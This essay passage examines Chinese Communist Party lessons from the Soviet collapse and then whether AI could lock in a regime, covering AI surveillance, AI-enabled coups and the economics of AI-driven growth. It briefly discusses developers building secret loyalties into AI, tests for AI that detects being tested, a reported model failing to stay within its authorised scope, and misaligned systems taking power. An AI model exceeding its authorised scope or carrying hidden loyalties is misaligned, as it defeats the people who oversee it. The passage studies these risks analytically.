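Li presents this as a correction to Western scholars such as David Shambaugh, who had described the Chinese writings of the 1990s as mostly blaming Gorbachev. The evidence about Brezhnev is good, but it does little to explain what caused the collapse. Several of the Chinese scholars cited Deng's speeches as their guide, and they were helping his side in a factional fight. They criticised the Soviet economy and mostly passed over political repression. Like Deng, they concluded that the Party had to keep the economy growing and could do without political reform.

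### The Party's inquiry and its long list of causes

The Party's inquiry ran from 1993 to 2004, according to The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2022). Shambaugh described the results in a talk published as the Brookings Institution's *China's Communist Party* (2008). He had compiled a table of more than 60 factors that Chinese analysts blamed, from an ageing leadership to alcoholism. The Diplomat article lists fewer causes, of which 17 are political, 15 social, 14 economic and 6 international. Only two of the international causes, containment and peaceful evolution, were the West's doing, while the others, such as the arms race, were Moscow's mistakes.

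These analysts began their accounts of the collapse with Stalin's personality cult. They treated Khrushchev as the first great communist reformer, although Mao had broken with Moscow partly because Khrushchev denounced Stalin. Shambaugh thought their work went deeper than that of Western specialists, who in his view mostly blamed Gorbachev.

A Central Committee meeting in 2004 endorsed the main conclusions, and the Party acted on many of them. Officials had to spend about three weeks a year at Party schools, where Shambaugh found that about 90% of the teaching covered skills such as budgeting and auditing. The leadership made retirement normal, whereas most communist leaders had left office by dying or being purged. It also let some townships hold competitive elections, though the experiment did not spread.

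Chinese analysts had concluded that the Soviet party decayed from its local branches upwards, so China's leaders set about reviving their own party's 3.5 million local organisations. The Chinese Party had begun to welcome business owners as members in 2001. Company law required firms to let their Party members organise, and by 2017 the Party reported cells in about 73% of private firms.

The Party also punished about 110,000 officials a year for corruption and other offences, and expelled about 25,000, or roughly one in 3,000 of its 73.4 million members. Since corruption was common, a dishonest official still had little to fear.

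### Xi Jinping and the loss of belief

The explanation narrowed again after 2008, as protests multiplied in China and the Arab Spring brought down several dictators. The Diplomat (2012) reported that a 2011 book by CASS researchers found the root cause in the corruption of the Soviet leadership under Gorbachev, not in the socialist system. Others still blamed the way the Soviet Union had put socialism into practice. According to Zuo, specialists on Soviet history mostly blamed the system, while Marxist theorists mostly blamed Gorbachev. The theorists gained the larger audience from about this time.

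In December 2012, a month after taking over the Party, Xi Jinping spoke to officials in Guangdong province about the Soviet collapse. State media did not publish his remarks, but a summary circulated among officials. In the version quoted in The Tech's *World and Nation* (2013), Xi said that Soviet ideals had wavered and that in the end "nobody was a real man, nobody came out to resist". The journalist Gao Yu obtained a fuller text, which China Change's *Beijing Observation* (2013) translates. In it, Xi says the Soviet army had become separate from the Party, so the men who seized Gorbachev in August 1991 lacked the means to exert power.

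The Diplomat's *China's Soviet Lessons* (2013) rejected the view that these remarks showed Xi opposed reform, and noted that the published evidence was thin. The remarks were almost certainly real, though, because in a 2018 speech that Sine translates, Xi reminded officials that he had said nobody was man enough to fight. He added that the Soviet party had taken power with 200,000 members, beaten Hitler with 2 million and lost power with nearly 20 million.

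Xi's account of the coup is only partly right. The plotters had tanks but lacked officers willing to kill civilians, and formal Party control of the army would not have changed that. The evidence better supports his broader point that by then few people would take risks for the Party.

In January 2013 Xi told the Central Committee that the rejection of Soviet history, Lenin and Stalin had thrown Soviet thinking into chaos. The Party published the speech only in 2019, and Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) gives an English version. The columnist Wang Xiangwei noted in *Xi Jinping's speech shows China's Communist Party is still haunted* that the People's Republic was turning 70 that year, an age the Soviet Union never reached.

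The Party's term for such rejection is "historical nihilism", which in practice covers any account of the past that damages its standing. Jiang had used the term in 1989. In April 2013 it appeared in an internal directive known as Document No. 9, alongside constitutional democracy, a free press and other supposed Western threats. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) expresses confidence that the text is authentic but uncertainty about whether it spoke for the whole leadership or one faction. Xi's later policies closely followed the directive.

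CASS also made documentaries about the collapse for Party officials in 2006, 2013 and 2022. Li Shenming, a former vice-president of CASS, was lead author on the first and last, which Sine compares. In 2006 Li discussed at length how a privileged class had robbed the Soviet public. He left this out of the 94-minute film of 2022, which defends Stalin and puts most of the blame on Khrushchev, Gorbachev and the West. Sine thinks the leaders' own beliefs may have changed less than the message they wanted lower officials to hear.

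Li recorded that officials who saw the first film in Shenzhen concluded that China had been right not to repudiate Mao. Deng's 1981 resolution on Party history had criticised Mao's errors but still honoured him as a founder. In November 2021 Xi secured another such resolution, only the third in the Party's history. It keeps that compromise and gives far more space to Xi's own years in power than to those of his predecessors.

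### From lessons to policies

| What Chinese analysts blamed | What the Party did |
|---|---|
| Slow growth | Faster market reform from 1992 |
| Inactive local branches | More Party cells, including in private firms |
| Corrupt and privileged officials | Anti-corruption campaigns |
| Ageing leaders | Retirement rules, later dropped for Xi |
| Attacks on Soviet history | Punishments for disputing official history |
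| An army that stood aside | Political control and purges of the army |
| The arms race | Military spending kept to a small share of output |
| Isolation from Western technology | Foreign trade and investment, then self-reliance |

Few of these policies came from the Soviet case alone. Any government has reasons to fight corruption, and Xi's campaign also removed rivals. The Soviet link is clearest in the policies on history. A 2018 law protects the reputation of revolutionary heroes, and since 2021 courts have been able to impose up to three years in prison for insulting them. Xi is also still acting on the lesson about the army, which suggests he doesn't think the problem is solved. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including one of the army's two top generals.

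China avoided the Soviet arms burden mainly by growing. Most estimates put its military spending at around 2% of output, compared with 15–20% for the Soviet Union. If the economy grows by 5% a year, a fixed share of output buys twice as much after 14 years. At 2% growth, doubling takes 35 years, and a government that wants military spending to rise at the old pace has to take a larger share. Following the lesson about military spending therefore depends on following the one about growth. A commentary in The Japan Times (2018) argued that Chinese leaders had taken the need for growth to heart but did not seem to be heeding all the other lessons.

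### The fear of falling behind in AI

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China still had weaknesses in the basic theory and core technologies of AI, and had to face the gap and work harder. That August the government issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. The government aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

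The five-year plan for 2026–30, which the legislature approved in March 2026, builds on that programme. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*, the plan mentions AI more than 50 times and aims to raise core digital industries to 12.5% of output. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) describes it as a bet on technology rather than consumption to drive growth. The planners hope technology will also make up for an ageing population and protect China from American export controls. If AI does the work itself, it could replace missing workers better than the machines that Soviet planners added.

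DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the plan is China's first since the United States and its partners restricted sales of advanced chips. These controls are a more immediate reason for self-reliance than the Soviet Union's experience. The Soviet case even counts against self-reliance, because isolation from Western firms widened the Soviet lag in electronics. Zuo writes that Soviet reform never got beyond the old system because the country did not open to the outside world. China's leaders can fairly reply that Washington closed part of the market to them. China also trades with nearly every country, which the Soviet Union never did.

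*China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) connects the plan with the armed forces' adoption of AI. Whether this leads to an arms race on the Soviet scale will depend on what it costs and how fast the rest of the economy grows.

### Lessons that conflict

Xi has given up one lesson of the Soviet collapse to pursue others. The Party had introduced retirement for its leaders partly because it had seen Soviet leaders grow old in office. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as Party leader without naming a successor. He is now 73, two years younger than Brezhnev was when he died. Xi may believe that only a strong leader can prevent a Chinese Gorbachev. But a system that depends on one man also depends heavily on his successor, as the Politburo found after it chose Gorbachev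 in March 1985.

Control can also hinder growth and invention. Chinese rules require public AI services to produce content that reflects "core socialist values", and a firm with a Party cell may hesitate to act independently. So far this has not stopped Chinese companies from building AI models that compete around the world, though they trail the best American ones. The harm may be greater in subjects where progress depends on open disagreement.

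Some Chinese scholars think the official explanation is wrong. In *The "Non-Deep" Causes of the Disintegration of the Soviet Union*, Zhao Huasheng argues that reform was necessary and that mistakes in carrying it out destroyed the union. He attributes the "betrayal" theory mainly to people who approach the question through ideology. Han Kedi found in 2011 that American policy towards the Soviet Union had been consistent for decades, so it cannot easily explain why the collapse came in 1991. Zuo objects that blaming a few traitors doesn't answer Xi's own question of why nobody came forward to defend the Soviet Party. She argues that the Party had come to serve its officials and had lost the public's support.

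Xi has sometimes said much the same. In January 2021 he told officials that the Soviet party had become a privileged group that protected only its own interests. In *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues), Neil Thomas sees this as a shift of emphasis from ideology to institutions, and connects it with Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality later that year.

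Xi's main account explains how the Soviet party fell better than it explains why. Khrushchev attacked Stalin 35 years before the Soviet collapse, and Gorbachev loosened the Party's controls because he thought the system was failing and hoped to save it. If the Chinese party teaches its officials only that Gorbachev betrayed the Soviet party, it may not prepare them to recognise the problems he was trying to solve.

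Shambaugh came to doubt that the Party was still adapting. In 2008 he thought, with reservations, that it could survive, but by 2015 he saw its growing repression as a sign of weakness, according to American Diplomacy (2015). Eleven years later the Party is still firmly in power, so repression may be a poor guide to how long a regime has left.

The campaign against historical nihilism has also damaged the research that produced the earlier lessons. In his collection with colleagues, Martin Dimitrov reports that Chinese scholars no longer do some kinds of research common in the 1990s, such as studies of how economic performance, ethnic unrest and military spending weakened communist states. Shen Zhihua, one of China's leading historians of the Soviet Union, bought his own collection of Soviet archives and once presented his findings to Jiang. A former student told The Diplomat that new restrictions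 had forced Shen to turn to other subjects. Five volumes of a nine-volume Chinese history of the Soviet Union came out in 2013. When Zuo wrote her survey about a decade later, the authors had still not submitted the other four.

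## Whether AI could secure a regime against collapse from within

The Chinese leadership's precautions against a Soviet-style collapse all depend on officials enforcing the rules, soldiers obeying, and the next leader wanting to keep the system. Several writers have argued that AI could remove much of this dependence on people. Their argument grew out of an older one about why totalitarian regimes have not lasted long.

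### Caplan: weak successors and richer neighbours

Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after twelve years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China turned towards markets after Mao. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or whether these were just unlucky.

Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes depend on finding successors as committed as their founders. A state with freer rivals must let its elite learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what the elite learns is demoralising. Without such rivals, the state could keep its future leaders away from foreign ideas. In highlights from the chapter that he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that the main dangers were a world government, which would leave no other system to compare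 it with, and any technology that solved the problem of succession, such as genetic tests for political temperament. He later quoted the passage about these tests in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*.

Caplan wrote more bluntly in a 2010 Econlib post that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power", and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. The survival of Cuba and North Korea supports a milder version of this claim. But a leader in 1985 would also have needed officers and officials willing to carry out the murders, and Caplan assumes they were available.

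Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had guessed a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the risk of "stable totalitarianism" over roughly the next century below 1%. Both are guesses about regimes that last for a thousand years or more. Neither covers the much more modest possibility that a great power's rulers use AI to hold on for an extra fifty years.

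### How a regime could store its goals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the fullest account of how AI might solve the problem of succession. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the tasks people can. They define a feature of society as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. A regime could therefore lock in one party's rule while leaving economic policy open.

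A written constitution leaves later generations to argue over what its founders meant. One proposal is that a regime with AGI could instead train a system on its founders' aims, have the founders question it about hard cases until they were satisfied, and save it. Storing several copies protects against random damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of recording a given item wrongly, a majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

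Storage alone isn't enough, because AI officials have to learn on the job, and learning might change their goals. The regime could therefore reload the saved original and have it examine them. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several tests:

- Put a copy of the official through simulated crises that it can't tell from real ones.
- Inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyal aims or an attempt to work out whether it is being tested.
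- Give several copies the same evidence in different orders, and see whether they reach the same decision.
- Return officials to an earlier, tested state as often as their work allows.

If some line of thought kept changing the AI's goals, the regime could forbid it, and in the extreme case stop philosophy altogether.

The philosopher William MacAskill applies the scheme to law enforcement in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He describes an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution and which all military and police machines consult when in doubt. Reloading the original AGI would be like asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant. He also imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Those copies would probably have been a danger to one another. Finnveden and colleagues had already pointed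 out that each copy of a person would pursue its own happiness, and they expect purpose-built AI to be easier to control.

The calculation about the copies holds only if their errors are independent. Any flaw in the original is also in every copy, including those that act as examiners. Finnveden and his co-authors consider the storage argument solid but are less sure that an AI's goals can be set correctly and kept from drifting. Their claim that such an institution could last for millions of years also assumes it dominates the world. MacAskill thinks a single country could do the same within its borders, but it would have to hold its own against other countries indefinitely.

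### Discontent that nobody reports

Neither the communist governments of 1989 nor their citizens knew how many people were ready to protest. Surveillance was labour-intensive. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people. AI can read messages and recognise faces for a tiny fraction of what those staff cost.

The best evidence on whether this deters protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy*, by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), matched more than 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras. To test whether these purchases reduced later unrest, the study used weather that makes protest more likely, because police buy cameras where they expect trouble and a simple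 comparison of places with more and fewer cameras would be misleading. Such weather raised unrest less in places that had bought more facial recognition.

This suggests that the technology worked, although places that buy more cameras may differ in other ways, such as having better-run police forces. The data on incidents also come largely from news reports, which censorship affects. Most of the incidents were local, so they provide little evidence about a national crisis.

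Facial recognition may protect a regime by taking away the safety of a crowd. Suppose the police can arrest 500 people in an evening. Each marcher has a 50% chance of arrest in a crowd of 1,000, but only a 0.7% chance in a crowd of 70,000, like the one in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. If cameras can identify 80% of the marchers and computers can then cancel their travel permits, each marcher faces an 80% chance of punishment however many turn out. People would therefore have less reason to wait for others to go first. They would join only if they cared enough to accept the punishment, or expected the government to fall before it could punish anyone.

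A regime can deter protest without knowing what people think. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts describe an "authoritarian data problem", in which people who fear punishment censor themselves, so an AI trained on what they write learns little about their real opinions. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, Yang tested this with an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data. The AI became less accurate at censorship as existing censorship and repression increased, and its accuracy fell further in crises, when people said what they really thought. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

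Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better AI can never remove the trade-off between missing real threats and flagging innocent people. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99% of each group correctly. It will catch nearly all ten threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone reduces the false alarms but misses more threats.

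Better AI could ease this trade-off considerably, though. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it would produce about 100 false alarms, few enough for police to check by hand. Some governments will also accept many false alarms. In Xinjiang, in western China, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people as suspicious. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them for "education and training", the official term for internment. Human checks may not help much. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared this system with five others, from Moscow's facial-recognition network to American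 licence-plate readers. They blame abuse partly on users' failure to follow the procedures for human oversight.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument is stronger where it concerns officials. During the pandemic, Chinese health apps gave everyone a green, yellow or red code, and red meant quarantine. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have mistaken this for an outbreak of disease. Officials whose careers depend on stability have reason to suppress warnings, or to invent them if their superiors demand vigilance. Soviet factory managers also falsified output figures. A government can bypass its officials' reports by installing its own sensors, but cameras record only what people do in front of them.

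AI could therefore have helped the Soviet bloc's governments identify organisers and frighten marchers, but it probably would not have helped them learn how little support they had. A ruler who does not know this may still stay in power for a long time if nobody dares to march.

### Officials who take the assets

In the invented example that illustrated Solnick's bank run, an official gains 60 points by taking the assets he manages and loses 100 if his superiors catch him. If the chance that they catch him is c, taking the assets is worth 60(1 − c) − 100c on average, which falls to zero when c is 37.5%. When c is higher, he stays loyal even if he is certain the organisation will collapse. Software that read every bank transfer and compared each official's spending with his salary might well raise c above 37.5%.

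It would have helped the Soviet Union less than the example suggests. Factories that turned bank balances into cash through cooperatives were mostly following the laws of 1987 and 1988, so a program that checked for illegal transfers would have let most of these transfers through. The republics that withheld taxes in 1990 and 1991 did so openly, so Gorbachev already knew who they were but still needed someone to make them pay.

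Replacing officials with AI would do more to secure a regime than monitoring them. An AI that ran a refinery would have no relatives to enrich by diverting fuel. Replacing officials could also leave nobody in a distant republic with the office, staff and following that leaders of the Soviet republics used to become heads of state.

### Soldiers who refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators now rely on others to stay in power, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Once AI can do this work, a small group, or even one person, could seize or keep power without these people's support. The paper mainly concerns coups in democracies, but the same reasoning applies to a dictatorship trying to survive.

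No government has yet reached that point. Iran had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but in January 2026 it still faced its largest protests since 1979, in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It still needed people who were willing to shoot protesters.

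In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow. Automated forces would have removed that obstacle to the coup, but the outcome would still have depended on who controlled them. If the defence minister, who was one of the plotters, had controlled them, the coup might have succeeded. If only President Gorbachev had controlled them, he could have sent them to arrest the plotters. Because such forces protect whoever controls them, rivals inside the regime have more reason to fight over that control. Davidson and his co-authors also warn that developers could build secret loyalties into an AI system before anyone else uses it. A dictator who can't read the code himself would have to trust engineers to tell him whether it contains any.

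Human forces are also less vulnerable to a single failure than identical machines are. In Beijing in 1989, one commander's refusal did not stop the other armies. If every armed robot runs the same software, one fault or one successful hacker could stop them all or turn them against the regime.

### Leaders who choose to open up

Aged leaders were a weakness of the Soviet system, and five of its seven leaders died in office. But ageing may matter less for dictators in general. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in other ways. A ruler who lived for centuries could also change his mind. MacAskill suggests that people may eventually be able to make their own beliefs permanent, and that a future dictator could rule a population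 made up mostly of AI systems and designed to approve of him. Both would require technology far beyond anything that exists today.

A simpler use of AI would be to screen candidates. Gorbachev's public record in 1985 was orthodox, but a system monitoring his private conversations would have recorded Shevardnadze telling him that everything was rotten, and might have flagged that he did not object. But many able officials thought the same, including some who had no wish to weaken the Party. If the Politburo had rejected all of them, it would have been left with men who saw nothing wrong. Gorbachev also may not yet have held the views that mattered most, in which case screening would not have detected them.

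The theory that AI could secure a regime against collapse from within is hardest to apply to the Soviet Union once Gorbachev was in charge. Between 1985 and 1988 the censors, the police and the Party apparatus still worked, and Gorbachev loosened their control from above. Obedient AI would have followed his orders. It could also have exposed the officials who were quietly blocking his reforms, so he would not have needed elections to get around them. AI could have stopped him only if it had been loyal to earlier leaders and their goals.

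To set up a guardian of this kind in 1975, the members of Brezhnev's Politburo would have had to give up their freedom to change course, including the freedom to remove a leader as they had removed Khrushchev. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its founders could not later change.

The Politburo would also have had to decide what the guardian should protect. An order to preserve socialism would have given it little guidance, because Gorbachev thought he was preserving socialism. Even a perfect copy of Lenin might have sided with him, since Lenin had brought back private trade in 1921 when the economy was in ruins. Finnveden and his co-authors recognise that it is hard to tell a change of goals from a sensible response to new facts. They suggest showing an earlier copy of the AI a fair summary of the later decision and asking whether that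 decision breaks a rule that should never be broken. A copy from 1975, shown the growth figures for 1985, might reasonably have approved a law giving factories more freedom.

An AI could protect a narrow rule more easily than a broad one. Article 6 of the Soviet constitution, for example, gave the Communist Party the leading role in the state until the Congress of People's Deputies amended it in March 1990. An AI that controlled the police could have prevented that vote. But by then Gorbachev had freed much of the press, closed the Party's industrial departments and let the deficit grow, all without violating Article 6. The AI would have preserved the Party's legal monopoly after the Party had lost its hold on the country.

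To act in time, an AI guarding the Soviet system would have had to foresee in 1987 where Gorbachev's reforms were leading, which his own advisers failed to do. An AI able to foresee that could have told him. He wanted to save the system, and good advice might have done more to help him than any guardian. But advice would not have helped if he had come to value openness more than the Party's power, as he probably had by 1989.

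### Machines that may not obey

All of this assumes that AI reliably pursues the goals its owners give it, which researchers call alignment. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody has solved this problem. They think it would be easier for a government that dominated the world, because it could forbid all other AI and then use slow, expensive methods to make its own safe. A great power with rivals could not do this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a decade while human decisions speed up much less. Rulers competing at that pace would have to trust their AI enforcers before they had finished testing them.

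Present AI systems are not reliable enough to secure a regime against collapse from within. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can hold back a product with this fault, but a regime that discovered it in its AI police force would have to correct machines that were already armed. One model's failure does not show that the problem is permanent, and OpenAI found this one before the public release. But a regime relying on AI to stay in power would need tests that catch every serious fault, including those that appear only in a real crisis.

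A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes power with AI makes it easier for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter has to trust the machines and can't easily use people to control them. The same applies to a government that has dismissed its human soldiers. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, claims that authoritarian states are just as unable as democracies to control autonomous AI. His argument is mostly about law, which can't punish a program. But while people still control the switches, a dictatorship can turn a program off without a court order, so he may underrate its options.

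Finnveden and colleagues note that rulers don't have to make their system permanent at once, and could first secure it for a few decades while they learned to build more dependable AI. Cautious rulers could also keep human officers beside the machines and give each the means to stop the other. While those officers remained, a crackdown could still fail if they refused to carry it out.

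## Whether a state secured by AI could still fall behind its rivals

When the Soviet Union ran short of workers, each extra machine added less to output. In the earlier example, eight times as much capital raised output by only 38%. If AI could do the workers' jobs, investment could add labor as well as machines, and eight times as much of both would produce eight times the output.

Rulers who use AI to keep power might therefore also escape the slowdown that worried Soviet leaders. But their rivals would have AI too, and whether they fell behind would depend on who had more of it and who used it better.

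### When investment can buy workers

*The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on growth under advanced AI, points out that once capital replaces labour well enough, adding capital alone can sustain growth, even without better technology.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be for output to grow by more than 30% a year. Using estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of chips, they estimated that an AI system that does one person's work would cost about $15,000 if its software were as efficient as the brain. At that price, a country with an economy like America's would have to invest about 20% of its output to grow that fast. By the same formula, a country that invested 28%, about as much as the Soviet Union did, could pay up to about $24,000 per AI worker for the same growth.

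This calculation needs no new inventions, because AI workers and machines produce more AI workers and machines. Trammell and Korinek's (2023) survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. A state that was bad at innovation could therefore still grow very fast by automating production. But Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation or shortages of land and energy might prevent such growth, and put the odds of it happening by 2100 at about even.

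### Work that AI cannot do

These results assume that AI can do nearly all the work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and output depends heavily on the slowest tasks, called weak links.

Suppose AI can do a share s of the work and does x times as much of it as people did, while people do the rest at the old pace. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is multiplied by 1 / (s/x + 1 − s).

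| Share of work AI can do | Output if AI does eight times as much | Output if AI does unlimited amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 4.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 7.5 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 8 times | no ceiling |

With AI in unlimited supply, a country that automated 99% of its work would produce ten times as much as one that stopped at 90%. Two rivals with equally good AI could therefore differ greatly in output if one left slightly more of its work to people.

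Governments partly control that share. If Party officials must approve every loan and new product, approvals will come only as fast as the officials can work. Democracies have their own delays, including local opposition that an authoritarian government could overrule. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition.

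In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. The paper is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines took over in the past. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, gives scenarios for 2030 that range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to growth of 15% a year.

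The share of work that AI can do may also rise as the economy grows. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, the data let firms automate more tasks, and capital eventually does almost all the work. A large economy that collected data widely would then have an advantage, whoever governed it.

### Bad investment, energy and chips

How much AI workers would have helped the Soviet Union depends on why its growth slowed, which economists still dispute. If the main problem was a shortage of labour, AI workers would have helped enormously. If Allen was right about wasted investment, they would have helped less, because planners would have sent many of them to obsolete steelworks and exhausted mines, and robots in the coal mines would have faced the same worsening deposits as human miners.

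AI might also have shown the planners where they were wasting money, but they kept expanding old steelworks even after Soviet studies had shown that this was wasteful.

AI workers need chips and electricity, so their number can grow with investment only if the supply of both grows too. Land and materials might also run short, according to a technical note by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. In the note's model, a country automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Countries where wages are low relative to what workers produce therefore automate later, so a poorer power could fall behind a richer one for reasons unrelated to its government.

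### Hayek and the AI planner

Better planning might reduce the waste. The classic argument that planners cannot do well enough comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and a cannery a thousand miles away switches to glass jars, although nobody there has heard of the mine. To get the same result, a planner would have to learn about the flood, the cannery's jars and every other user of tin, and then decide who could most easily do without it.

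The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1960s that computers could do what the market does. Soviet supporters of a national computer network had similar hopes. In 2016, Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted that big data would give planning a larger role.

Computers help most with calculating the plan. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012 that, with standard methods, the computing required can rise with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of products. Doubling the number of products would then require about eleven times as much computing. Real plans should be easier to calculate, because most products need only a few others as inputs.

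Hayek was more concerned with how planners would get the knowledge in the first place. A foreman knows which machine overheats on humid days but may never have written it down. Sensors and AI systems in every factory could record much of this, and an AI manager with no bonus to protect would have less reason to lie about it than a Soviet manager did.

But some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. Nobody knows how many customers would pay a week's wages for a new kind of coat until someone makes a few and offers them for sale. Planners could run such trials and adjust prices, but the more freely they let prices and producers respond, the more their system would resemble a market.

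AI would probably have let Soviet planners run the economy of 1970 much better than they did. It is less clear that AI would let planners keep up with a market economy where firms also had AI and used it to change their products constantly. A state secured by AI could avoid this problem by leaving most prices to the market, as China does.

### Frey: refining and discovering

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that central control does the most damage when technology is new. He argues that bureaucracies can drive catch-up growth because they know what to build. Finding out what to build next takes many people trying different things at once. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that were running rival experiments, while officials directed the work in Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's attempt to build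 a counterpart on the edge of Moscow.

Frey also applies the argument to capitalist countries. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production methods. The close ties between firms that made this possible then slowed Japan's move into software. The United States had forced IBM to sell its software separately and broken up the telephone company AT&T, which made it easier for new firms to compete.

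Frey thinks both of today's leading AI powers are becoming more centralised. In China, politically reliable firms get the licences and credit, but DeepSeek, one of the most inventive Chinese AI companies, had few political connections. Local officials also chase targets such as the number of patents, which produces many worthless ones. In the United States, a few large companies dominate, incumbents lobby for rules that protect them, and contracts stop engineers from joining competitors. Nvidia, according to Frey, supplied about 92% of the specialised processors used to train language models.

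Some of Frey's evidence is out of date. He wrote that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a set of puzzles that tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version. When a much harder version, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

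The new scores don't refute his historical argument. The improvement came partly from new training methods, as he had expected, and from companies competing fiercely. But those companies were very large, so concentration has harmed AI less so far than he feared. Japan's slowdown after 1990 also had causes besides its industrial structure, including a collapse in property and share prices.

For an AI-entrenched power, the argument could work in either direction. Soviet leaders feared independent organisations because these might become an opposition. A government with dependable AI surveillance could risk letting thousands of firms experiment, since it could catch the first sign of political trouble. But the same tools would make it easy to interfere, and founders who expect interference will divert effort from their products to winning allies in government.

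### The gap between American and Chinese AI

China is the closest thing to a test of this, but not a good one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, although this second estimate is still only a rough guide to China's position.

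The ranking was the same in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Xiaomi said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, ahead of the other leading open models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

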